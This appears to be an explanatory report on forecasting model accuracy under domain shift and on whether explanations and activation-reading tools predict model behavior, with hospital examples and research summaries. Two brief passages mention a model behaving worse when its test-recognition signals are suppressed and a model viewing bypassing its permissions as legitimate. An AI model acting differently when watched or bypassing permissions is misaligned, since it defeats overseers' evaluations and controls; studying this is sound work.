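All of these methods fail in the flipped-label case, where people start to call cats dogs. The pictures are the same as before, so the model's confidence and the rate of agreement between networks don't change, and a rival model has no new cases on which to disagree. Every method still forecasts about 95% accuracy, even though the true accuracy is 5%.

Garg and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Even an evaluator who knows everything about the source domain, and exactly which inputs occur in the target domain, cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy unless the evaluator's assumptions leave only one possible relation between inputs and answers in the target domain. So no single method can be right for every kind of shift.

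The shift can be more ordinary than flipped labels. Suppose half the patients at a clinic have a certain infection. Of those, 90% have a fever, compared with 30% of the other patients. A simple model predicts "infected" for everyone with a fever and is right 80% of the time. Another clinic wants to use the model but knows only that 36% of its own patients have a fever, compared with 60% at the first clinic. Two explanations fit this lower fever rate.

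| | A fever means what it did before (covariate shift) | The infection is rarer (label shift) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a patient with a fever is infected | 75% | 25% |
| Share of all patients infected | 35% | 10% |
| Accuracy of the model | 83% | 72% |

The records from the first clinic and the temperatures from the second are identical in both columns, so any method that uses only these data gives the same answer in both cases. It can't be right in both, because the correct answer is 83% in one and 72% in the other. Other information can help identify the correct explanation. For example, the second is more likely if the infection is influenza and it is July. Diagnosing 30 randomly chosen patients would also usually show which is correct, since about 10 of them would be infected under the first explanation and 3 under the second.

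### Using these forecasts to choose a model

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two X-ray classifiers that scored 95% and 90% on the same test set, and it has no diagnoses of its own yet to check them against. The higher score is a reason to try the first classifier first. The reason is stronger if the vendors trained both on similar data and the hospital's images differ from that data in ordinary ways, such as brightness. It is weaker if the extra 5 points could come from a shortcut. A one-point gap would be hardly any reason, because external tests often change the ranking of models with similar scores.

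On this evidence, the hospital should not put an accuracy figure for its own patients in a contract or a safety case. The unlabelled methods are still worth running, because they take little effort and a bad result is informative. If the share of cases above the confidence cutoff falls from 95% to 70%, or if networks that used to give the same answers no longer do, something has changed, and the hospital should find out what before going further. A good result is weaker evidence, because a model that relies on a shortcut can give wrong answers with high confidence, and similar models can give the same wrong answers.

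The overall score is almost no help in forecasting performance for particular groups of patients. The hospital can apply a confidence cutoff separately to its patients over 75, but the cutoff has to be right for that group, which a vendor with few older patients in its test set cannot have checked. The X-ray experiment suggests that the hospital should also compare the two classifiers within each group once it has diagnoses, because the one with the better average may be worse for some patients.

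## Asking for an explanation in place of evidence: the argument and the replies

After comparing test scores and running its own unlabelled X-rays through a model, a hospital may still not know how well the model will work on its patients. Someone on the buying committee might then ask the vendor to explain how the model reaches its answers. The vendor could send heat maps highlighting the lungs, and the committee might feel reassured. An *explanation* here is any account of why a model gives its outputs, from a ranking of the inputs that mattered most to a description of the model's internal workings.

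Some researchers think such a request replaces the hospital's question with an easier one. No single source makes the whole argument, so the version below combines claims from several.

1. Someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know whether it will work in the target domain.
2. A test score from the source domain does not show that it will.
3. Decision-makers therefore often ask for an explanation of the model's outputs.
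4. An explanation of outputs on familiar cases does not show that the model will work in the target domain either.
5. So the original question is still open, although people may believe they have an answer.

### Where the premises come from

Grote and colleagues begin their review by asking whether a model's performance in training can justify relying on it elsewhere. They answer that the standard theory gives no guarantee once the data come from a different distribution.

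There is some evidence that people then turn to explanations. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that people often rely on explanations to restore confidence when data are unstable and models perform unequally across patient groups. Another review, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, holds that clinicians must understand why a model reached a conclusion before they will trust it, and that regulators now expect this. Shen's *Trust in AI* (2022) collects similar statements from companies, journals and the standards agency NIST. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that some clinics already use heat maps to check the quality of X-ray software. In the study it describes, the maps were worse than radiologists at locating abnormalities.

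Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver trust or transparency in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation on internal and external data as a more direct route to the same goals. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already use many treatments without knowing how they work, and that evidence of a tool's accuracy matters more than an explanation of how it works. Cao and Yousefzadeh (2023), in *Extrapolation and AI transparency*, favor explanations but say they omit a key component: whether the model is making a decision beyond its training data.

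The last step, that people may think they have an answer, comes from Babic and colleagues. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, they caution against requiring after-the-fact explanations of medical AI. In a passage quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they use the term "ersatz understanding" for a false impression of understanding the model better. An editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, similarly treats predictive accuracy, the faithfulness of an explanation and benefit to patients as different properties, and holds that evidence of one is no substitute for evaluating the others.

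The argument applies only to explanations offered as evidence that a model will work. Someone refused a loan may instead want an explanation to help contest the decision, and a developer may want one to help find a bug.

### What an attribution measures

The most common explanations are *feature attributions*, which give each input a number for its contribution to the output. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, with the numbers shown as colors. The simplest method uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. Two popular alternatives, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the case with a baseline, such as the average case or a black image. Their attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and the baseline.

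An input can have a SHAP attribution of zero and still affect the model's estimate. Suppose a bank's model uses only a credit score, and gives an applicant with a score of 650 a 70% chance of repaying. If the average estimate for all applicants is also 70%, SHAP gives the credit score an attribution of 70 − 70 = 0. The attribution at 650 is zero whether the model's estimate at 660 is 80%, 60% or 70%, provided that the average stays at 70%.

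Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this is a general problem. Their result covers every method whose attributions add up in this way and that treats each feature as if it were alone when the features do not interact. Suppose a user sees only the attributions for one case and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near that case, such as "the output rises with the credit score" and "the output falls". Tossing a coin gives the user a 50% chance of being right whichever description is true, and no rule for reading these attributions can guarantee a better chance under both.

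The theorem applies only to types of model flexible enough to combine one behavior near the case with almost any behavior far from it. Ordinary neural networks are that flexible, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model of a given type, so a particular attribution may still be right, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found that attributions failed on average in experiments with eight standard datasets. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related failure for much simpler functions, in which only one group of features is correlated, and shows that attributions to groups of features can avoid it.

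Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. For example, an evaluator can test whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis by removing it and running the model again. The researchers who swapped the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays did much the same. But this kind of test depends on somebody suspecting the watermark first.

### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

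In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts that the user does not already suspect. They planted shortcuts in the training images for models that read hand X-rays, read knee X-rays or identify dog breeds. One shortcut was a hospital tag, which they added to all the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The others were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned a shortcut, they added it to images from other classes and checked that the model usually switched its prediction to the class linked with the shortcut.

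The researchers tried heat maps from four attribution methods, a ranking of training images by their influence on the answer, and TCAV, which measures how much a user-named concept, such as "stripes", influences the answer. Heat maps and TCAV could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but did poorly on the blurred background even then. Heat maps also raised false alarms. When the researchers gave tagged images to models that ignored tags, the maps still resembled a map that highlighted only the tag. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated pictures score near 0, the average similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, depending on the method and the task.

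Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had been warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
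|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Even without a warning, heat maps and TCAV lowered its median rating to 3, while the sound model's stayed at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, a mild response to a model that depends on an irrelevant mark.

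Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity measures behind the first part of this study are hard to interpret. On one measure, pure noise scored 0.965 and a perfect heat map scored 1. They instead tested whether explanations contain any information about a shortcut, even if people cannot see it. For each of three shortcuts, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that did not, then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model it came from. On explanations from models it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

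This shows that the weakness lies partly in how people read explanations. But the images showed only simple shapes, and the classifier had learned from models with the same shortcut it later had to detect. To use this method, a hospital would need a collection of models with a fault it does not yet know about.

### The worst case

Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025) prove in *Explaining Models* that a simplified explanation can be worth nothing to a decision-maker who guards against the worst case, even if people could read the explanation correctly.

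The problem arises with any summary that leaves things out. For example, a regulator might receive only the average net benefit per trip for each of two self-driving cars, where net benefit is a single number that counts time saved and accidents caused. The averages are calculated for a city where half the trips are on wet roads.

| | Dry roads | Wet roads | Average, 50% wet | Average, 80% wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
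| Car A | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Car B | +30 | −10 | +10 | −2 |

The summary is enough for a regulator who cares only about the average in this city, because they can approve either car. It isn't enough to tell the cars apart, which a regulator needs to do if they care about the worst conditions or work in a rainier city, where car B does more harm than good.

Reporting wet and dry roads separately would fix this example, but a car could still fail in one kind of wet weather. The theorem covers every explanation from a family described by a fixed number of coefficients, such as straight lines or polynomials of a given degree. For all but a finite number of possible inputs, the true model could give any output and still have the same explanation. So whichever action the decision-maker takes, the worst outcome consistent with the explanation is as bad as the worst outcome with no explanation.

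The proof makes several assumptions. The explanation method must not change a model that is already simple enough, and it must explain a blend of two models as the same blend of their explanations. Yang and colleagues argue that leading methods such as SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs around one case, broadly meet both conditions. The payoff of each action must depend on a single measure of the output. The most important assumption is that nobody can rule out any bounded relation between inputs and outputs beforehand.

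Yang and colleagues prove the opposite for a decision-maker who cares about the average. If inputs and outputs affect the payoff separately, an ordinary least-squares summary (the best-fitting simple formula) is as good as knowing the whole model. But the summary must use exactly the mix of inputs that will occur in use, because there are always mixes arbitrarily close to the right one for which the guarantee fails. Yang and colleagues present this as a problem of sampling error, but a domain shift has the same effect, as in the rainier city.

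The worst-case theorem is not a reason to prefer tests, because the results of 10,000 tests are also a finite list of numbers. Without further assumptions, they put no limit on what the model does with an untested input. Random tests can support claims about rates, such as "the nurses will miss fewer than 2% of urgent patients", but not a claim that no patient will ever come to harm.

Hullman argues in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that most explanations are calculated from the case and the model's output, so they add no new information about the patient. An ideal reasoner who knew how the inputs and outcomes were related would gain nothing from them, but an explanation may help people notice something they had overlooked. Hullman therefore recommends specifying the decision, working out how much the details of a case could improve it at best, and measuring how much people improve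 when they have the explanation.

### Mechanism as a guide to new settings

Yang and colleagues point out an exception to their theorem. If theory rules out some of the possible models, a simplified explanation can be useful even for the worst case. For example, if theory shows that a treatment's benefit never decreases with age, the benefit to the youngest patients is a lower limit on the benefit to everyone else.

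A serious reply to the substitution argument is that scientists often use knowledge of a mechanism to predict what will happen where they have no data. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, give the example of scurvy. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in a controlled trial that lemons were an effective remedy, and the British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797. But the remedy kept failing for more than a century, and nobody knew why. Some suppliers had boiled the juice or stored it in copper, and others had replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Once scientists identified vitamin C as the active ingredient, they could explain these failures, and manufacturers could make the vitamin cheaply.

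Lind's trial was like a good test score. It was correct for the fruit he used, but it could not show which changes to the fruit would matter. Once people knew about vitamin C, they could judge a new batch of juice without first giving it to sailors.

But unlike vitamin C, which explains scurvy, a heat map explains a model. Boge and Mosig separate methods that explain how a model works from methods that use a model to learn about the world, and they argue that explanations of either kind should be testable. In one of their examples, from particle physics, researchers suspected that a neural network had learned to use certain physical quantities, so they removed the information about those quantities from the data. The network's performance collapsed, which supported the explanation but did not show how the network stored the information.

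Knowing how a model works internally can also improve a forecast. For example, when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's test-recognition signals, its misaligned behavior increased, which was a reason to expect worse conduct in real use than the ordinary test results suggested. Such work, known as mechanistic interpretability, uses experiments on a network to find the parts responsible for a behavior. Grote and colleagues consider it promising but describe the field as young.

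### Carrying a result over with causal assumptions

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when a causal result from one setting holds in another. In the simplest case, their transport formula is

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P\*(*z*), summed over every value of *z*.

The star marks the target domain. The term do(*x*) means that someone brings *x* about, for instance by giving nurses a triage tool, rather than observing who happens to use it. The outcome is *y*, and *z* is a characteristic that differs between the domains. The formula takes the result for each value of *z* from the source experiment and weights it by how common that value is in the target.

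Suppose a teaching hospital runs a randomized trial of a triage tool, and a smaller hospital with fewer experienced nurses wants to know what the tool would do there.

| Nurse on duty | Urgent patients caught without the tool | Urgent patients caught with the tool | Share of patients, teaching hospital | Share of patients, smaller hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 88% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
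| New | 60% | 80% | 20% | 70% |

At the teaching hospital, nurses caught 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88% of urgent patients with the tool and 82.4% without it, a gain of 5.6 points. For the smaller hospital, the formula gives 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 80% = 83% with the tool and 68.4% without it, a gain of 14.6 points. The smaller hospital can therefore expect to catch a smaller share of urgent patients than in the trial but to benefit more from the tool. The only local information it needs for this calculation is its staff roster.

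The arithmetic is the same as reweighting a test score for common and rare cases. Pearl and Bareinboim add a way to tell whether the reweighting is valid. The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what and marks each variable that arises differently in the two settings. The formula holds if, once *z* is known, none of the marked differences further affects the outcome.

Different diagrams can lead to different forecasts from the same data. Suppose the two hospitals' nurses are equally experienced, but the smaller hospital takes longer to award the title of "senior nurse", and the table classified nurses by title. The result should then carry over without reweighting, and the correct forecast is a gain of 5.6 points rather than 14.6. If instead the new nurses at the smaller hospital ignore the tool, they would catch 60% with or without it, and the overall gain would be 0.6 points. The hospital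 could not have discovered either problem from the trial data or the roster.

A feature attribution describes how the model turns inputs into outputs, so it does not supply the diagram, which has to describe how patients, nurses and outcomes affect one another. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but they accept that explanation methods generally do not provide evidence about causal effects.

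### Finding faults before a trial

Cinà and colleagues defend explanations on more practical grounds. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often do not represent the patients who will receive the treatment. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something clinically implausible, its developers can discard it before the trial begins. Grote and colleagues recount a well-known case in which an explanation revealed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

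Critics of explanations accept their use in auditing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. An explanation can also describe the shift in the data instead of the model. Steinhardt's *Distribution Shift Through the Lens of Explanations* describes training a language model to state in words how two datasets differ, which can reveal shortcuts that people miss when they inspect the data.

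An explanation that exposes a fault is usually stronger evidence than one that looks fine. As an invented example, suppose 30% of the models on the market depend on a serious shortcut, and inspecting heat maps catches 40% of these but raises a false alarm for 10% of sound models. An alarm then raises the chance that a model depends on a shortcut from 30% to 63%, while a clean inspection lowers it only to 22%. A clean result is weak evidence whenever the method misses most faults, so heat maps are least useful to a hospital that wants reassurance.

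Critics also say that explanations do not work for individual patients. Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mostly to certain types of data, such as images. A highlighted region of an X-ray does not show what the model recognized there, because a single pixel has no meaning. In a health record, an attribution might single out a patient's glucose level, and a doctor can judge whether that makes sense. This is a fair limit on the evidence from image studies, but the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to tables of measurements too. The doctor may correctly learn that glucose contributed to the prediction and still be wrong about how the prediction would change if glucose rose.

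### Better explanations

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that critics ask too much of explanations. Scientific models are also approximations, and scientists learn from them by testing the hypotheses they suggest. An explanation of a model can be used in the same way if its users acknowledge its limits and check it against data. Oh defends explanations as a source of hypotheses for research, and excludes generative models and proprietary systems. A hospital that treated "the model relies on the lungs" as a hypothesis would still have to test it.

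In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose two criteria for deciding which explanations to trust. A single method should give consistent explanations for relevantly similar cases, and different methods should agree with one another. They treat the first as a precondition for the second, because several methods could agree and all be wrong.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) note in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that feature attribution methods often give very different answers about which features were important, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. They suggest treating an explanation as a statistic, a small set of numbers that summarizes a complicated function, and asking what question it answers. A counterfactual explanation, for example, gives the change to an input that would have produced a different output,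 which has a clear meaning but only for that one case.

Bordt and colleagues count a model's error rate as the same kind of statistic as an attribution. An error rate summarizes how often the model is wrong for a given mix of cases, and an attribution summarizes which inputs affected its output. Neither was calculated on data from the target domain. An explanation could therefore meet both of Schuster and Boge's criteria and correctly show that a model uses the lungs, without indicating how the model will handle images from a new scanner.

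### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel identified a problem with extrapolating from a mechanism, which he called the extrapolator's circle. To apply a result from rats to people, a scientist has to know that the relevant mechanism is the same in people. But if learning that requires studying the effect in people, the rat study is no longer needed.

Steel's solution is to compare the two mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison produced by mold, causes liver cancer in rats much more readily than in mice. To judge whether people respond more like rats or mice, researchers can compare how the livers of all three species process the poison, without giving people a dangerous dose. This still requires evidence from the target, but much less than a full experiment would.

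Vitamin C passes this test, because someone who knows the mechanism can measure the vitamin in a barrel of lime juice without waiting for sailors to fall ill. The transport formula passes only in part. The smaller hospital can count its experienced nurses in an afternoon, but it has to watch some new nurses use the tool to learn whether they follow its advice.

With an AI model, one part of the mechanism is the same everywhere, because the hospital runs the same software as the vendor. The other part is the relation between the images and the patients' diseases, and an explanation of the software does not show how that relation differs at the hospital. The software may also process unfamiliar inputs in ways that explanations based on familiar ones do not describe, so experiments are needed to determine whether such explanations predict new behavior.

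Explanations therefore help most when they reduce what has to be measured in the target setting. If a vendor's explanation shows that a classifier finds collapsed lungs by detecting chest drains, the hospital can predict without a trial that the classifier will have trouble with untreated patients, because they have no drains. But to predict that the classifier will work, the hospital would need to know every feature it relies on and confirm that each one still goes with the disease among the hospital's own patients. It would probably be easier to diagnose a few hundred patients and score the classifier on them.

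This narrows the argument's fourth premise. An explanation can be evidence about a target domain when someone combines it with facts about that domain, so the mistake is to accept the explanation without collecting those facts.

### What counts as a familiar case

The argument assumes that we can tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones, and researchers disagree about how to do that. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, use a geometric definition. Each training case is a point, with one coordinate for each feature. The *convex hull* of the training set contains every point that is a weighted average of training cases. A model interpolates when a new case falls inside the hull and extrapolates when the case falls outside.

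In their example, the patients in a training set are 25 to 60 years old, but the Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient is outside the hull, although neither the age nor the ethnicity is unusual by itself. Yousefzadeh and Cao want models to report such cases, along with the features responsible, so that a person can review them.

But with many features, nearly every new case is outside the training set's convex hull. Yousefzadeh and Cao cite Balestriero and colleagues, who concluded that above about 100 dimensions, learning "almost always amounts to extrapolation". To be inside the hull, a new case must at least be within the training set's range on every feature. With 1,000 training cases, a new case from the same distribution has a 99.8% chance of being within the range on any one feature. With 1,000 independent features, its chance of being within the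 range on all of them is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. Its chance of being inside the hull is lower still, because the hull is much smaller than the region those ranges cover.

By this definition, a model extrapolates on most of its own test set, including cases it gets right, so being outside the hull can't by itself be a sign of failure. Yousefzadeh and Cao agree that a case outside the hull doesn't have to come from a different distribution, although they cite evidence that both people and models make more mistakes there. A model can also fail on cases inside the hull. If people start calling cats dogs, the model will get cat pictures wrong even if it has seen every one of them before.

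The dispute matters less to a hospital, because using a score from elsewhere to predict how a model will do on the hospital's own patients is extrapolation in the everyday sense, whether or not those patients fall inside the hull. The geometric check is useful for a model with a dozen measurements per patient, where it can show a doctor that nobody in the training data was both as old and as light as the patient. It is less useful for a model that takes the pixels of an X-ray as input, because it would flag almost every patient.

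## Testing whether an explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs

A buyer can test an explanation of a model's behaviour before relying on it. One person studies the explanation and predicts what the model will do with new inputs. Another person predicts its behaviour on the same inputs without seeing the explanation. If the first person does no better, the explanation is not evidence of how the model will handle new cases, even if it sounds sensible.

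Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed this test for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* and called it *counterfactual simulatability*. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it correctly says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model works. Chen and colleagues found that models' explanations often led to wrong predictions, and that more plausible explanations did not lead to better predictions.

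### Running and scoring the test

The test has four steps.

1. The vendor writes down the explanation before anyone runs the model on the new inputs.
2. Someone else chooses the inputs. They should include cases where the explanation and common sense lead to different predictions, and a buyer should take them from the target domain.
3. Two people, or two AI agents, predict the model's output for each input. They have the same information, except that only one of them has the explanation.
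4. The evaluator runs the model and scores both sets of predictions.

In a hypothetical example, a language model reads nurses' notes and flags some patients as urgent. The vendor explains the flags by saying that the model reacts to the word "chest". Two people estimate the chance that each of four edits to a note will change the model's answer.

| Edit to the note | Estimate without the explanation | Estimate with the explanation | Did the answer change? |
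|---|---|---|---|
| "Chest pain" becomes "pain" | 60% | 90% | Yes |
| The patient's age goes from 70 to 30 | 50% | 10% | No |
| "Chest pain" becomes "pain behind the breastbone" | 20% | 80% | Yes |
| A note about a sprained ankle gains "no chest pain" | 20% | 70% | No |

A common way to score such estimates is to count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, square each estimate's distance from the result, and take the average. A lower score is better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The person without the explanation scores 0.27 and the person with it scores 0.14. Most of the gain comes from the breastbone edit, where someone using common sense would expect no change. The ankle note counts against the explanation, because the model evidently does not react to "chest" in every context.

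Four edits are far too few to draw a conclusion. Suppose the explanation changes whether a yes-or-no prediction is right in 15% of cases, and raises accuracy by 5 percentage points overall. The evaluator would need about 230 cases before the 95% margin of error was smaller than the gain.

Even an explanation that perfectly predicted the model's outputs would not show whether those outputs were correct. For example, a patient with pain behind the breastbone may be having a heart attack, and a doctor would still have to decide whether the model's new answer is wrong.

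### Tools that read a model's activations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran this test on a large scale in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), with AI agents as the predictors. They did the work in a fellowship program at Anthropic and called their method CHIVE ("Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits"). An investigating agent reads 30 responses that a model gave to the same prompt, usually one from a real chatbot conversation. It looks for unexpected behavior and then edits the prompt to find the cause.

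Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). It got the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. For example, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The investigating agent then renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, and the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. This suggests that the original names had misled the model.

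Each edit became a test item. A second agent read the conversation and a description of the edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the frequency of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers kept only clear cases, in which the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15. The edits with little effect were still plausible candidates, because the investigating agent had chosen to test them.

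Some of the predicting agents could also use a tool that reads Gemma's *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in words. A *sparse autoencoder* splits an activation into separate features, each with a short label. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing edits that mattered from those that didn't, on 1,294 items. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

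| Predicting agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model and when the agents could use the tools more often. An overnight automated search for better instructions did not help either.

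The tools changed the agents' answers, sometimes for the better. But the tools' outputs mostly described what was already visible in the conversation and almost never connected a cause to its effect. Among 479 edits that mattered, the natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly described the causal link for three.

The autoencoder's descriptions could also mislead the agent. In one conversation about the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as a default setting for another tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the agent concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity. The agent's estimated probability that changing the default would matter fell from 56% to 32%, but changing it eliminated the behavior.

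These tools had worked in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. A secret word can stand out in the activations because it appears nowhere in the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause was usually in the prompt, so an agent that could read the prompt needed the tools less. The comparison also excluded methods that alter activations, because altering them is close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The comparison is therefore not evidence against the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's test-recognition signals.

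Anthropic uses activation-reading tools in its system cards, for example to support a claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it viewed doing so as illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive. They tested mostly simple behaviors, and the tools may do better on more sophisticated ones, but the tools' answers are hard to check there.

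A tool that can't confirm a cause might still suggest one. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where the natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They described each behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tool had found the causes, but the older models could often guess them without it.

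### Training a model to predict its own answers

The edits and their measured effects can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to predict how edits would change their own answers. On conversations held out from training, including simulated risky situations from a different source, both models had AUC scores within 0.03 of the score for Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

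The researchers also tested the models on a task that the training did not target. Each prompt contained a hint, such as the user's opinion in a moral dispute or a professor's supposed answer to an exam question. The model had to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer. "Yes" was correct half the time, so we can calculate the following accuracies from the published hit and false-alarm rates.

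| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Smaller Qwen, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Larger Qwen, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Larger Qwen, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training helped in all four cases, but unevenly. The larger model still answered "no" to nearly every question about users' opinions, although it ranked the cases better than you would expect from its yes-or-no answers.

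The models had probably not learned to introspect, because a Llama model trained on the same data about the smaller Qwen predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. Qwen, trained on the data about Llama, also predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did. This helps evaluators, who can train a different model to make the forecasts. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a paper from November 2026, has since used the CHIVE pipeline to make training data about a newer Qwen model.

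Training the models to write explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders on shifted data

Sparse autoencoders had already done badly in a test with a domain shift. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used them to build *probes*, simple classifiers that read a language model's activations to determine something about its input, such as whether a sentence mentions a living room. If the autoencoder's features correspond to real concepts, a probe built on them should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and so should work better after a shift.

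The researchers trained probes on eight datasets and tested each on 300 shifted examples. Some shifts changed the language of the text, and one replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary probes on the raw activations did better overall than probes on the autoencoder's features. Adding the autoencoder probes to five standard methods also did not help across 113 datasets without a shift.

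The feature labels had some value. For three datasets where the autoencoder probes had done poorly, the researchers asked a language model to rank each probe's eight features by how relevant their labels were. Using only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for one dataset and 0.052 for another, but the third needed all eight features.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results for sparse autoencoders in 2025 and gave research on them a lower priority. CHIVE tested them on a newer model and a different task, and again found no benefit. Better autoencoders might change this, but for now a vendor's list of labelled features is weak evidence that a model will perform well in a new setting.

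### Predicting which rule a small model has learned

The best evidence that a model's internal workings can be used to predict its behavior on new kinds of input comes from very small models. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(((", but only the counting rule accepts "))((". The training data contained no strings of that kind.

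All the models scored at least 99% on held-out strings from the source domain. On strings where the counting and nesting rules give different answers, some models followed the counting rule, others leaned towards the nesting rule, and 18 used only the first bracket. The test scores did not reveal these differences, as with the retrained image classifiers that scored equally well on ImageNet.

Li and colleagues looked for a sign of the difference in the models' *attention heads*, the parts that weight each position in the input. In some models, a head consistently separated the positions where more brackets had closed than opened from the rest. The nesting rule needs this information, so the researchers predicted that these models would follow that rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the strings that only the counting rule accepts.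 About a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head, so the prediction missed them.

The baseline forecast used only the training settings, such as the number of layers. The table gives the AUC for identifying the models that followed the nesting rule.

| Information used | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a bracket-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
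| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models with familiar settings, the explanation based on the heads predicted behaviour less well than the baseline. For models with unfamiliar settings, the heads had some predictive value, while the baseline was little better than guessing. In both cases, general statistics that required no theory about brackets predicted behaviour slightly better than the heads did.

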